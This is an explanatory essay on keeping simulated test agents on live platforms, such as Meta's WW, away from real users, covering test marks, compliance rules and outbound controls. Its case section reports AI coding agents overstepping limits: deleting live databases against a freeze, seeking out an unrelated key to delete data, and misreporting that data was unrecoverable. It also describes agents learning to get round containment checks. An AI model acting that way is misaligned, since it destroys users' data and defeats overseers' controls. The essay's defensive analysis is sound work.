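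Digi appealed, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Case C-77/21* (2022). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for, and may keep it no longer than necessary. The court had to interpret both principles. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*, it found on the first that copying customer data into a test database can be compatible with the original purpose.

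The time limit is harder to meet for a simulation that runs every day than it was for Digi, which was fixing one fault and could have deleted the copy when it finished. A daily simulation has no end point, so its operator has to set an expiry date for each copy. Training makes deletion harder still, because an agent that has learned from real people's messages may retain parts of them after the engineers delete the data.

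*Article 16 ICT systems acquisition, development, and maintenance* (2024) sets a stricter rule for banks and other financial firms in the EU. Their non-production environments may store production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form. Firms may make temporary exceptions for specific tests if the responsible function approves and the firm's risk managers know about it. Because the rule covers non-production environments, a read-only agent working directly on the live platform seems to fall outside it, although the agent may see more personal data than any test database holds. The GDPR still applies to what that agent does.

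### What the security standards require

Security standards generally assume that testing and production happen in different places. Control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires organisations to separate and secure their development, testing and production environments. According to High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.31 Separation of Development, Test and Production Environments*, the related guidance allows the separate domains to be physical or virtual. A full copy easily meets this requirement. A company running WW would have to argue that the privacy rules and the mechanism layer amount to a virtual boundary, and show an auditor how they enforce it.

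The standard covers test data separately, in control 8.33. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information* lists measures including access controls that match production's, authorisation and logging whenever someone copies data between environments, and deletion immediately after use. If Digi had deleted its test data immediately after use, the hacker would have found nothing.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, comes closer to the case of a WES. Its requirement 6.5.3 calls for access controls that separate pre-production environments from production. A note to the requirement, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*, allows this separation to be logical instead of physical when tests use production infrastructure, as long as vulnerabilities from the testing can't harm production systems. Requirement 6.5.5, in WithPCI's *Requirement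 6.5.5*, bars real card numbers from pre-production environments unless those environments have the same protection as other systems that hold card data.

A synthetic population conflicts with requirement 6.5.6. As quoted in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.6*, the requirement is that organisations must remove test data and test accounts "before the system goes into production". Read narrowly, this covers leftovers from development, so a company could create a synthetic population after launch without breaking it. But the standard also states an objective for each requirement, which organisations can choose to meet in their own way, and the objective here is that test accounts "cannot exist in production environments". A company with an unusual design would normally want that flexibility, but in this case the objective is stricter than the requirement.

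The assessor's checks don't help either, because they include looking for test accounts on live systems after software updates, and a platform that changes its code thousands of times a week has always just been updated. The rule exists because attackers can use test accounts to get into a system, and that risk applies to WW too.

The simplest solution is to keep the simulated world away from card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, and systems that could affect its security. A simulated population that only posts and sends messages may never need to touch these systems. One that buys and sells goods would need a stub, which records a payment without making it, at the point where the real payment system begins.

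## Marking test accounts and carrying the mark through every service

Shadow tables and synthetic populations work only if the platform can tell test agents from people. The platform can mark a test account with a flag, which lasts as long as the account does and which any service can look up. It can also label a request for one piece of work, such as sending a message, and each service then has to copy the label when it passes the work on. One tap on a screen can set off requests between dozens of small programs, called microservices, and many of them have no other reason to check whose account is involved.

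At Meta, the mark starts with the account. Ahlgren and colleagues write that the platform needs a limited ability to identify bots so that it can keep their log data apart from real users' data. Facebook could do this with little change to production code because it already had "gate keepers and configurators", settings that change how the code behaves. Meta does not seem to have published how the mark travels between its services. Uber and the delivery company DoorDash also test on their live systems, and their engineers have described their labels in detail.

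### How a request gets its label

*Multi-Tenancy in a Microservice Architecture* (Gud, 2019) describes Uber's label, called "tenancy", which lists the product, the kind of traffic and any further details, in that order. A test request might carry `product-foo/testing/TID1234`, and a real request `product-foo/production`. The edge gateway, the service where outside traffic enters, attaches the label. Every service that handles the request must copy the label into any requests it makes as a result.

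Most services only pass the label on, but some act on it. Gud's examples are a service that skips its phone-number check for test users and a payment service that replaces the bank with a stub.

The gateway can determine the label from the account. *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* (Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi, 2022) describes how an Uber developer links test accounts to a temporary test environment. The gateway checks the user ID on each request against a table of these links and adds the matching label, so the developer can test with the ordinary phone app. Anything a test account creates, such as a trip or an order, also counts as a test.

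WW couldn't rely on a gateway alone, because its agents call Facebook's internal libraries directly, bypassing any gateway. The mechanism layer is the natural place to add the label instead.

### One message, step by step

Suppose the scammer agent messages its target, also a test account, on a platform that handles labels roughly as Uber and DoorDash do.

1. **Front service:** It looks up the sender, finds the test flag and labels the request.
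2. **Queue:** It places the message in a queue, from which other services collect work when they are ready. The label goes into the message's header.
3. **Database:** A messaging service collects the message and stores it. The label determines whether it goes to a separate test store or into the production database with the label beside it.
4. **Notification service:** This service collects the same message, reads the label and records a notification without sending it.
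5. **Analytics:** The logs of all these steps include the label, so that analysts can leave them out of the production figures.

Each service applies its own rule to the label. Zhong, Gud and Herrera (2024), in *Setting up Kafka multi-tenancy*, explain that at DoorDash a service can list the labels it accepts from a queue and skip everything else. The advertising team's live service accepts only real events, because test events could have harmed the algorithms that choose advertisements. The logistics team considered it safe for its live services to process both real and test events. An engineer therefore has to know the rule in every service that might collect a test message to know where it will end up.

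When test and real records share a table, Uber (2024) also passes the label with queries that cover a range of records, so that the database can filter the results. But if a developer forgets the filter in a search for recent posts about Leeds, for example, real users will see the agents' posts.

Uber can tolerate this weakness better than a social network because most of its services act on one account at a time, so using a test account already limits the effects. Only a few Uber features, such as matching riders with drivers, connect accounts. On a social network, search, news feeds and friend suggestions all connect accounts, and a forgotten filter in any of them could leak test activity to real users.

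### Where the mark gets lost

A label attached to a request can disappear when work continues without that request, most clearly in background jobs. Srivastava and colleagues found that direct requests pass the label on automatically, while events that start work later do not. The common fix is to store the label inside the event so that the later job can restore it. But a job that no request started has no label to inherit. For example, a program that runs on a timer every night to email people about unread messages has to check the flag on each account.

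Caches, which keep recent results for reuse, can also lose the mark. Suppose a test agent asks for the most popular posts in a town and the platform caches the answer under the town's name alone. The next real user who makes the same request gets the answer prepared for the agent. Gud therefore argues that caches, like databases, must store the mark with the data.

A batch export can drop the mark from thousands of records at once. If an analyst copies a table of messages into another system but leaves out the column that holds the mark, the agents' messages look like everyone else's in the copy. Totals, such as a daily message count, are harder to repair because they don't list the accounts that sent the messages.

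Other companies' systems may never receive the mark. DoorDash removes nearly all such labels from traffic that enters or leaves its network, according to *Leveraging OpenTelemetry For Custom Context Propagation* (Gud, 2021). This keeps internal information from outsiders and stops them from adding labels of their own. An outsider who could add a test mark might get past a phone-number check that test users skip. At Uber, a real user's request with a test label could also fail without anyone noticing, because the alerting system doesn't page engineers when test traffic fails.

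Finally, some services were built before the mark existed. CNCF's *Testing asynchronous workflows using OpenTelemetry and Istio* (2025) points out that this kind of isolation requires engineers to adapt services to pass the mark on, and to make queue consumers choose which messages to process. At Uber, live queue consumers receive both real and test messages. The company expects them to handle both, and any that can't will process test messages as real.

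Adapting every service takes years. Gud described Uber's design in 2019, but *Testing at Uber*, a slide deck by Tsui and Liu (2024), still lists "context propagation" (passing labels between services) under "What's next?". Two months later Uber described software that does this, so the slide probably refers to extending the work.

### Forty steps

Small losses add up along a chain. Suppose a request passes through 40 steps, each of which keeps the mark 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. Once a step drops the mark, later steps have nothing to copy. The share of requests that arrive unmarked is

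$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 0.039$$

or about 3.9%. If the agents send 100,000 messages a day, about 3,900 of them reach the last step looking like real ones. Raising each step to 99.99% brings the share down to about 0.4%, or 400 messages a day.

Services can also restore the mark by looking up the account again. If they do this after steps 10, 20 and 30, only the last ten steps can affect whether the mark arrives, and the share of requests that arrive without it falls to about 1.0%. But a service between two lookups may already have acted on an unmarked request.

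Real losses are unlikely to be independent. A more typical fault is an old service that drops every label it receives. If 4% of requests pass through that service, the overall loss is about the same as in the example, but it affects only certain features. For instance, every group invitation might arrive unmarked while every private message keeps its mark. This kind of fault is easier to find, because a single test request along each route would expose it. Until someone finds and fixes it, the mark provides no protection for group invitations.

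### Why an unmarked request counts as real

At Uber, all requests count as production by default, according to Srivastava and colleagues. If a request has a label but the gateway can't find the matching test environment, it also counts as production and goes to the ordinary production service. They don't consider this a concern, because other layers of isolation remain in place.

Treating unmarked requests as real is a sensible default because nearly all traffic comes from real users, and platforms were serving them long before test labels existed. A platform that treated unmarked requests as tests would lose real people's messages whenever a service dropped the label identifying them as real.

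To fail closed, a platform would have to mark real requests as well, so that services could block any request without a mark. Uber's format already has a production label, so the obstacle is lost marks. If real requests lose their marks as often as test requests do in the example, the platform would block 3.9% of them. To block no more than one real request in 100,000 over 40 steps, the platform could lose the mark at each step only about once in four million times.

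Engineers could first log unmarked requests and repair the services that produce them before blocking any. They could also fail closed only where a mistake would reach a person. Before delivering a message, the platform could look up the flags on both accounts and refuse delivery if only one is a test account or if either lookup fails. This check doesn't depend on the 40 steps before it, as long as the request still identifies both accounts correctly.

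### Test prices on financial websites

On 3 July 2017, several financial websites showed Amazon, Microsoft and other Nasdaq shares all at $123.47. Amazon had opened that day at $972.79. Bindi reported in *Amazon, Apple, Google stock prices go haywire* that Zynga, a games company that had opened at $3.65, appeared to have risen about 33-fold.

The prices were test data from the feed that distributes quotes and trades for Nasdaq-listed shares. In Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017), a Nasdaq spokesman blamed data providers, including Google and Bloomberg, for distributing the test data improperly. Google replied that its data partner had received the prices from Nasdaq. *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies' Stock Prices Crashing* (Corvo, 2017) reports that nobody completed a trade at the false price.

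The data probably had no mark that the providers could have checked. UTP Plan's *UTP SIP Transmission Schedule*, a later version of the feed's timetable, warns that the feed may broadcast "unmarked test data" on its production channels outside market hours. Recipients have to protect their own systems, and the time of day is their main way to tell test data from real data.

On 3 July the market closed at 1 p.m. because of the holiday. On such days the timetable ends the feed's day at 5 p.m. instead of 8 p.m., and Nasdaq told recipients to delete everything that had arrived after 5:16 p.m. Software that assumed a normal day would still have been treating the feed as live then. Nobody appears to have confirmed this explanation, but it fits the spokesman's remark that the test data goes out every day, usually without such trouble.

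In November 2017 the feed's operators introduced separate channels for weeknight tests, which run between 9:30 and 10:30 p.m. A company that doesn't listen to those channels can't mistake the test data on them for real prices. The timetable's warning about unmarked data on the production channels still applies, though. UTP Plan's *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026) sets 6 December 2026 as the date for moving to sessions of about 23 hours, if the exchanges are ready and regulators approve. Trading would start at 9 p.m., so the present weeknight test window would fall within trading hours, and the time of day would become much less useful for recognizing test data.

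### A tsunami test on people's phones

In the tsunami case, the test message did carry a mark. On 6 February 2018, the US National Weather Service issued a routine monthly test of its tsunami warnings, and people along the East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean received what looked like real warnings on their phones. The weather service told NPR (2018) that at least one private company had released the test as an official warning. AccuWeather, a private forecaster that had sent the notifications to its users, replied that the header contained the word "TEST" but the codes meant for computers were those of a real warning.

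The weather service said after investigating that it had confirmed the tsunami alert was coded as a test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tsunami alert startles Jersey Shore, East and Gulf Coasts* (2018). Newsday cites a Washington Post review that found the alerts all began with a "T" for test and that earlier tests had used the same type of coding.

That evening AccuWeather (2018) blamed the weather service again, but described the fault differently. It now said that the codes conflicted, with one element indicating a real warning and another a possible test, and that its system had treated the message as real because people may have only minutes to escape a tsunami.

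The evidence favours the weather service on whether there was a test code, but AccuWeather's later account may still be right that other parts of the message looked real. Daryl Herzmann, a systems analyst at Iowa State University, made a similar point after another false alarm that May. He said in AccuWeather's *Miscoded test Tsunami Warning wrongly distributed in Alaska and causes public concern* (2018) that a person would see "Test" throughout the text of such messages, but that automated systems may look at other parts.

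AccuWeather's default is reasonable for tsunamis, because ignoring a real warning could lead to deaths. But it also sends a test to the public whenever the mark is in doubt. The sender can reduce that doubt by marking the message as a test in every field that software might read.

The May incident shows how copying can remove a mark. Alaskans heard a test on television and radio as if it were a real warning. The weather service told Insurance Journal (2018) that it had coded the test properly, but an abbreviated retransmission had lost the coding. Herzmann found that two copies had gone out. The first broke off about halfway through, before the test flag, while the second was complete and systems read it correctly. The following month, Claims Journal (2018) carried a different explanation, that a vendor's server had failed to recognise updated test codes. If Herzmann is right, a flag at the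 start of the message would have survived the cut. It would not have helped if the vendor's server was at fault, because the receiver also has to recognise the flag.

### When a person uses the wrong account

A person can send a test through the live system before any software can mark it as a test. On 10 February 2026, Michigan State University texted thousands of people about an "active violence incident" on its campus, three days before the third anniversary of a deadly shooting there. ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan State mistakenly sends out ‘active violence’ alert on Tuesday* (2026) puts the alert at 10:51 a.m. and the correction at 10:53. Michigan State University (2026) explained that staff run a required monthly test in a designated test environment, but that someone had accidentally sent this message through the live system. It promised stronger safeguards.

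A similar mistake happened at the University of California, Davis, in August 2025. According to Campus Alert Archive, a drill message went out without the word "DRILL", and a correction followed 16 minutes later.

Meta's one-click account switch leaves room for the same kind of mistake. If an employee posts a test from a personal account, the front service finds no test flag, so it and every later service treat the post as real. Better propagation would not help, because the post never had a flag.

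This risk is an inference, because Alshahwan and colleagues report no mistakes from the switch. But even a very low error rate would matter at the scale of the Test Universe. If 21,000 employees each switched accounts twice a day, and one switch in 100,000 led to a post from the wrong account, there would be about 150 such posts a year.

Most of these posts would probably only puzzle the employee's friends, though some might reveal an unreleased feature. Meta could make the active account obvious, for example by changing the colour of the whole screen. It could also limit unreleased features to test accounts. That would prevent the mistake for those features, but it would also stop employees from deliberately testing them among their real friends.

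## Limiting what a test agent can do

A test mark helps only if some service reads it. Engineers can also restrict the agent itself, so that it can't make a harmful request or lacks the permission to complete one. In a web-enabled simulation, these restrictions can come from the mechanism layer, the platform's privacy rules and the agent's credentials.

### One friend request, check by check

Suppose the scammer agent is looking for a new target, and Ann, a real user, fits the description. On a platform with every control in place, the agent would have to get past five checks to reach her.

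1. The agent searches for accounts, and the mechanism layer removes real users from the results. Without this check, the agent can choose Ann.
2. The agent asks to send Ann a friend request. The mechanism layer accepts only actions on a fixed list. Friend requests have to be on it, because the scam depends on them, so the layer also rejects any recipient outside the simulation. Without the recipient check, the request goes on to the production code.
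3. The layer counts how many requests the agent has sent in the past hour. This limit treats Ann like any other recipient, so removing it does her no harm while the other checks work. If they fail, the limit determines how many people the agent reaches before an engineer stops it.
4. The production code applies its privacy rules, which do not allow a test account to contact Ann. Without them, the code goes ahead and tries to add the request to her account.
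5. The platform checks the agent's credentials, which allow changes only to test accounts. Without this last check, Ann receives the request.

Ahlgren and colleagues mention restricted visibility, restricted actions, rate limits and privacy rules. They don't say how WW combines them or what credentials its agents hold, so this sequence is one plausible arrangement.

If one check is missing, another usually stops the request, so Ann notices nothing and the gap can stay open for months. Engineers should therefore treat a refusal at a late check as a fault in the earlier ones. For example, if the credentials stop a request to Ann, the search filter, the recipient check and the privacy rules have already failed.

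### The mechanism layer as a barrier

The mechanism layer works well against simple agents because they can act only through it. An agent that picks from a list of actions can't perform one that isn't on the list, however large the reward would be. But an agent that can run its own code may be able to call the platform without going through the layer.

The layer has to check what an action does as well as what it is called. A group invitation or a photo tag would notify Ann, just as a friend request would. If the layer checks recipients only for friend requests, the agent can still reach her.

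In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported accidents and attacks as offline simulations and ran five current AI models in them. Some runs included checks on the agents' tools, such as lists of allowed actions, spending caps and restricted credentials. Harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with such checks, or about 4%. The team then altered some scenarios to get around the checks, and the share rose to 98 of 352, or 28%. Many checks had matched only the form of an action. For example, one model fetched data from a forbidden source in all three sessions after the data moved to a path that wasn't on the site's list of restricted paths. These totals combine several kinds of check, so they don't show how well any one kind works.

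A rate limit mainly reduces the harm from a gap in isolation. If 100 agents can each send ten requests an hour and a gap stays open for eight hours overnight, they can contact at most 8,000 people. If each agent could send one request a second, the maximum would be 2.88 million.

WW's mechanism layer has an unusual weakness because it is also part of the experiment. Ahlgren and colleagues want software to search automatically for the settings that best hinder scammers. If the recipient check were one of those settings, the search might turn it off. The layer can also offer agents actions that the platform has not yet released, and each would need its own recipient check. The safest arrangement is to keep the isolation rules in a separate component that the search can't change. Ahlgren and colleagues do draw a separate "conceptual isolation layer" in their diagram of a WES, but they also count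 the mechanism layer as a means of isolation.

### Privacy rules that agents learn to break

The privacy rules that separate test accounts from real ones protect ordinary users too, so the company has strong reasons to maintain them.

Blocks do sometimes fail. Egan (2018), Facebook's chief privacy officer, told users in *Letting People Know About a Blocking Bug* that a bug had undone some of the blocks people had placed on others between 29 May and 5 June 2018. It affected more than 800,000 users, and people they had blocked might have been able to message them again. If Facebook had used the same kind of block to keep test agents away from real users, the bug could have let some agents contact them during that week.

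Ahlgren and colleagues propose training some WW agents to break the same privacy rules that help isolate them from real users. If an agent succeeds where it previously failed, a recent code change has probably introduced a bug. For example, a change that accidentally opens friends-only photographs to everyone would let the agent see another test account's pictures, which is what the test is meant to detect, but it would also let the agent see real users' pictures.

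The danger may be greatest when engineers test a change before releasing it. If the simulation runs the new code while real users still have the old version, only the agents can exploit any security hole the change introduces.

A second barrier helps only if it can hold when the privacy rules fail. Let $A$ be the event that the privacy rules have a hole on a given day, and $B$ the event that the second barrier has one. The chance that both are open is

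$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

If two barriers each fail on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. If the second barrier calls the same privacy code as the first, it fails whenever the first does, so both fail on one day in 1,000. The second barrier therefore needs its own code and data, and the change under test must not be able to alter either.

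A synthetic population can help separate test agents from real users, because the platform can keep a list of the accounts that belong to it. Before an agent acts on or observes another account, a separate program checks whether that account is on the list. If a bug opens everyone's photographs, the agent still can't open a real user's, because that user's account is not on the list.

The test population needs a membership check because its accounts share the live platform's tables with real accounts. An agent that follows friendships between test accounts may never reach a real user, but a search result or a guessed account number could lead it to one. Alshahwan and colleagues attribute the Test Universe's secure isolation to its containing only test accounts, and Ahlgren and colleagues similarly expect a synthetic population to need no extra restrictions. That seems too optimistic for agents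 that look for holes in the privacy rules, unless Meta also has a membership check that neither paper describes.

### Why learning makes gaps more dangerous

Scripted tests can pass through a gap in the isolation only if their steps lead to it. The 39 tests that Tuli and colleagues kept vary the type of content and the reason for the report, but they always follow the same sequence of post, report and review. Running them 1,000 times repeats the same 39 combinations.

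A learning agent keeps trying new combinations of action, recipient and timing. Suppose one combination in 100,000 lets an agent contact a real user. If 100 agents each try 1,000 random combinations a day, one of them will find it after about a day on average. Real users may be excellent targets for an agent playing a scammer, so reinforcement learning could teach it to repeat an accidental contact.

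The platform should block any request that would contact a real person, give no reward for it and end the run, so that an engineer can find out how the agent got that far. If the platform only penalised the agent for contacting real people, the agent would have to contact some of them before it learned to stop.

Ahlgren and colleagues also propose an arms race, in which the mechanism layer gets better at frustrating scammers while the agents learn to get around each improvement. This is a sensible way to prepare for real scammers, who also adapt. But it extends the circularity to the mechanism layer, because the agents would be learning to get around a layer that also helps to contain them.

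### Credentials that work only on test resources

A credential is a key or password that a program presents to show what it may do. Under the principle of least privilege, each program should have only the permissions that its job requires. A test agent should therefore hold credentials that work only on test accounts and test data.

The service that changes the data has to enforce the agent's restrictions. An agent on a large platform would rarely write to a database directly. To add a friend, for example, it would call a friend-request service, which has its own key to everybody's friend lists. If that service uses its own key without checking the agent's, limiting the agent's key doesn't protect real users' friend lists.

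#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

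SaaStr says the biggest fault was the lack of separation between development and live data. Lemkin had not realised that the database he used to try out his app was also the live one. The agent had direct access to it, so only his instructions protected the records.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by building an offline version of the accident. A user asked an agent to fix a bug in an app whose automated tests recreate a table in the live database, so running the tests to check the fix wiped 1,206 records. The agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions. They wiped nothing in 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. The experiment supports the explanation, but Lemkin's agent may have deleted the data in a different way.

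Instructions were much less effective. For accidents that the models often repeated, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions after the user's message restated the rule. Two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, did better in the Replit scenario, where they asked for permission and deleted nothing. But each tool was tested in only three sessions, and an agent that usually asks for permission is still less safe than one without a key to the live data.

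Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had begun separating development and live databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. Replit's documentation says the agent can now change the development database but can only read the live one, through a read-only copy. The agent's workspace and the published app both use the name `DATABASE_URL`, but it points to a different database in each.

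The agent can still affect the live database, because publishing an app copies the agent's structural changes, such as new or deleted columns, from the development database to the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages, so the agent may still be able to change an outside database if the user has stored its password in the app's settings.

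Copying an app on Replit used to copy its database address too, so the original and the copy shared a database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

#### Later cases

Similar accidents have continued, often because an agent could reach more than its task required. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a case from March 2026 in which Alexey Grigorev put a new website on the same infrastructure as an existing one, DataTalks.Club, against the advice of Claude, the AI model he was using. He later had Claude clean up some duplicate resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes infrastructure according to a description in a file. The file covered both sites, so Terraform's "destroy" command removed both, along with two and a half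 years of records. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. Grigorev now reviews Claude's plans and runs any destructive commands himself.

The following month, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to delete a storage volume, searched for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the key for managing web addresses, but it worked for everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

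Railway offered narrower keys, including ones restricted to a single environment. A key restricted to the test environment would have made the deletion fail. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, admits that the company's process for creating keys didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data. The case also shows that engineers need to search the machine an agent runs on for other keys, as well as limit the ones they give it.

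Antipov (July 2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov draws a lesson about the consequences of unrestricted permissions.

These agents were doing development work, not taking part in a user simulation, but each could reach live data from its working environment, as a test agent on a production platform can.

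### Direct calls or the real interface

The PocketOS deletion was also easier because the agent sent its command to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

WW calls Facebook's internal libraries directly, which is efficient but skips any check that exists only in the app or in the code that handles web requests. For example, if Facebook's app asked people to confirm a friend request to a stranger, the scammer bot would never see the question.

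Facebook's spam detection may not catch a stray request either. Facebook exempts the test users it provides to outside developers from its systems for detecting spam and fake accounts. According to an older Facebook post, these test users don't need monitoring because they can't interact with real people. That is reasonable while the isolation holds, but it removes a safeguard that would be useful if the isolation failed. WW's accounts may follow different rules, and a scam simulation might need the detection systems switched on.

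An agent that taps through the real app, as Meta's automated app-testing tool does, has to pass the same outer checks as a person. But it can press every button it finds, including ones that send something outside the platform. Engineers would have to find and block the dangerous buttons, and a new version of the app might add more.

Direct calls with a short list of actions are probably the better choice for isolation, as long as the decisive check is in code that every route uses. Railway made this kind of fix after the PocketOS deletion by adding the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. On a social platform, the equivalent would be putting the membership check in the code that delivers friend requests, so that it would stop a request to Ann whether the agent had called a library or tapped a button.

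## Messages, payments and other effects outside the platform

Railway's 48-hour delay works because the company keeps the deleted volume on its own servers and can postpone erasing it. A company can't take back an email once the recipient's mail provider has it, and can only send another to apologise.

Engineers can usually repair a leak inside the platform. If a test agent sends Ann a friend request, they can delete it, perhaps before she next logs in. WW relies on such repairs when it cleans up at the end of a run, but no clean-up can remove a text message from Ann's phone. Refunding a charge to her card adds a second transaction rather than erasing the first, and she may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. If the platform publishes a file by mistake, other people may keep copies. A courier company that receives a test order may send out a driver.

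These effects can also reach people who don't use the platform. The non-interference formula doesn't cover them, because $R$ contains only real users and $\mathrm{out}$ describes what the platform shows those users. For example, the formula still holds if a test agent sends an invitation email to Ann's mother, who has no account. To rule out such effects, engineers have to add everyone the platform can contact to $R$ and count each message as part of what the platform shows its recipient.

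Ahlgren and colleagues' isolation requirements don't mention email, payments or calls to other companies. WW's agents use the production back-end, so when one agent messages another, the code that emails people about unread messages may also run unless something stops it.

### The ways out

Most large platforms have several outbound paths, and each needs a control that acts before anything leaves.

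| Way out | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Email and text messages | A stranger receives a test message | A stub, or delivery only to test inboxes and phone numbers |
| Push notifications | A real user's phone shows a test alert | Delivery only to registered test devices |
| Payments | A real card pays for a test order | The payment provider's test mode |
| Published files and pages | Outsiders copy test content | Storage that outsiders can't open |
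| Partners' systems | A partner ships goods or runs an advert | The partner's test environment, or a stub |
| Employees | Staff spend time on an invented case | A test agent in the employee's role |
| Any other connection | An agent uses a route that nobody listed | Egress denied by default |

Egress is network traffic that leaves a controlled environment. When engineers deny egress by default, the network blocks every outgoing connection except those to approved destinations.

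Denying egress can't replace the other controls on a shared platform, because the same server and mail provider handle email for both the agents and real users. If engineers block the connection, real users stop receiving email, and if they allow it, the agents' messages can leave too. The shared services therefore have to allow or block each message individually. Denying egress works better on the machines that run the agents' own programs, or in a full copy of the platform, because neither serves real users.

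### Email and notifications

An email stub replaces the mail provider. It accepts a message, records the address and text, and reports it as sent. Engineers can then check what the platform would have sent.

The notification service uses the stub only for messages that carry the test mark. If marks got lost as often as in the earlier 40-step example, and each unmarked message led to an email, about 3,900 emails a day would go to the real provider.

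Engineers can make these emails harmless by giving every test account an address on a domain the company owns, so that any unmarked email arrives in a test inbox. Invented addresses and phone numbers are riskier because some may belong to real people. Company-owned addresses don't help when users enter an address themselves, such as when they invite a friend to join. For those features, the platform has to check the recipient, or the mechanism layer has to leave the feature out.

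A test with access to a real mailing list can email real users. On 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent some subscribers an email with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". Integration tests check whether separately built parts of a system work together. Next TV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern* (2021) reproduces the full body of the email: "This template is used by integration tests only." HBO Max apologised that evening and blamed an intern. According to KSAT's *Yes, it was the intern* (2021), some recipients suspected a marketing campaign for a new show.

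The subject and body of HBO Max's email both identified it as a test, but only a human reader would have understood that, after the email had already arrived. HBO Max's apology didn't explain how the test came to use real addresses. If the test system had held only test inboxes, the intern's mistake would have reached a few colleagues at most. The email did little harm because it had no real content, but a test bill or a test warning about a hacked account would have caused more trouble.

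### Payments

Payment companies often provide a test mode, so their customers don't have to write a stub. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, gives each business separate test and live keys. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a call with a test key returns a simulated payment without involving a bank or card network. By default, Stripe doesn't email receipts for these payments. Businesses can pay with special card numbers, such as the one in Stripe's *Test your integration* that simulates a successful Visa payment. These numbers work only in the test environment, which doesn't accept real cards.

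A lost test mark is therefore much less dangerous for payments than for email. If an agent pays with a test card and some service drops the mark, the payment service will use the live key. The test card doesn't work with that key, so no money moves, whereas an unmarked email is still sent. This protection works only if the agent never has a real card. Stripe prohibits its customers from testing in live mode with real payment details.

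The opposite mistake, leaving a test key on a live website, can cost a shop money because anyone who knows a published test number can place an order that appears to be paid for.

The test environment can also affect live customers. Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, so an engineer who changes a setting during a test may change it for real customers too. Stripe's newer sandboxes keep all their settings separate, but engineers can still email invoices from them. If someone has copied a real customer's email address into the test records, that customer may receive a bill.

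### A training exercise on live websites

On 4 December 2018, a trainee submitted a live order while Google was teaching a group to use its system for buying advertisements. A blank yellow rectangle then appeared on websites and apps in the United States and Australia for about 45 minutes, according to the BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake*, which draws on a Financial Times report.

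According to AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops!*, the order paid more than $20 per thousand views, far more than other advertisers were paying, and displaced other buyers. Publishers traced it to the account of The Iconic, an Australian fashion retailer, but Google said the retailer was not responsible. AdExchanger confirmed at least $1.6 million of spending, and its sources estimated that the total may have exceeded $10 million.

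Google stopped the campaign but couldn't take back the views it had bought, some of them through other companies' exchanges. It agreed to pay the publishers and promised controls to prevent a repeat.

A spending cap would have limited the damage even if the trainee had still reached the live system. The confirmed spending alone averages about $36,000 a minute. At that rate, a $1,000 cap on training accounts would have stopped the campaign in about two seconds, if the system counted the spending promptly. A training system with no connection to the exchanges would have prevented the mistake, but trainees would not see how live exchanges respond to their orders.

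### What a stand-in leaves untested

When engineers replace a service with a stand-in, they stop testing that service. In Stripe's sandboxes, for example, the identity verification product performs no checks, so an online marketplace that simulated sellers signing up with false documents wouldn't learn whether the product would catch them. Disputed payments also follow a simpler process in the sandboxes than in live mode.

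A stand-in may also fail too rarely. Real mail providers reject some addresses and deliver some messages late. If a stand-in reports success every time, engineers won't find out what the platform does when a password-reset email never arrives.

Stripe advises against using its test environments for load tests because the tests may hit request limits. Engineers who simulate thousands of shoppers at once may therefore have to write their own stub, which is likely to resemble the real service less closely than Stripe's sandbox does.

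Even an accurate stub can become wrong as the real service changes. For example, if a courier company starts requiring a phone number with every order, a stub written before the change might still accept orders without one. Simulations would then pass while real orders fail. Stripe's sandboxes can become outdated in a similar way, because Stripe copies a business's live settings when the business creates the sandbox, and later changes may not carry over.

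Engineers can look for drift by regularly sending the same requests to the stub and to the partner's test environment and comparing the responses. This won't catch differences between the partner's test environment and its live system. Stripe's agreement rules out checking for those with a small purchase on a real card. The business can instead watch for unusual failures in real customers' payments, although this finds a fault only after it has affected them.

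### Employees as a way out

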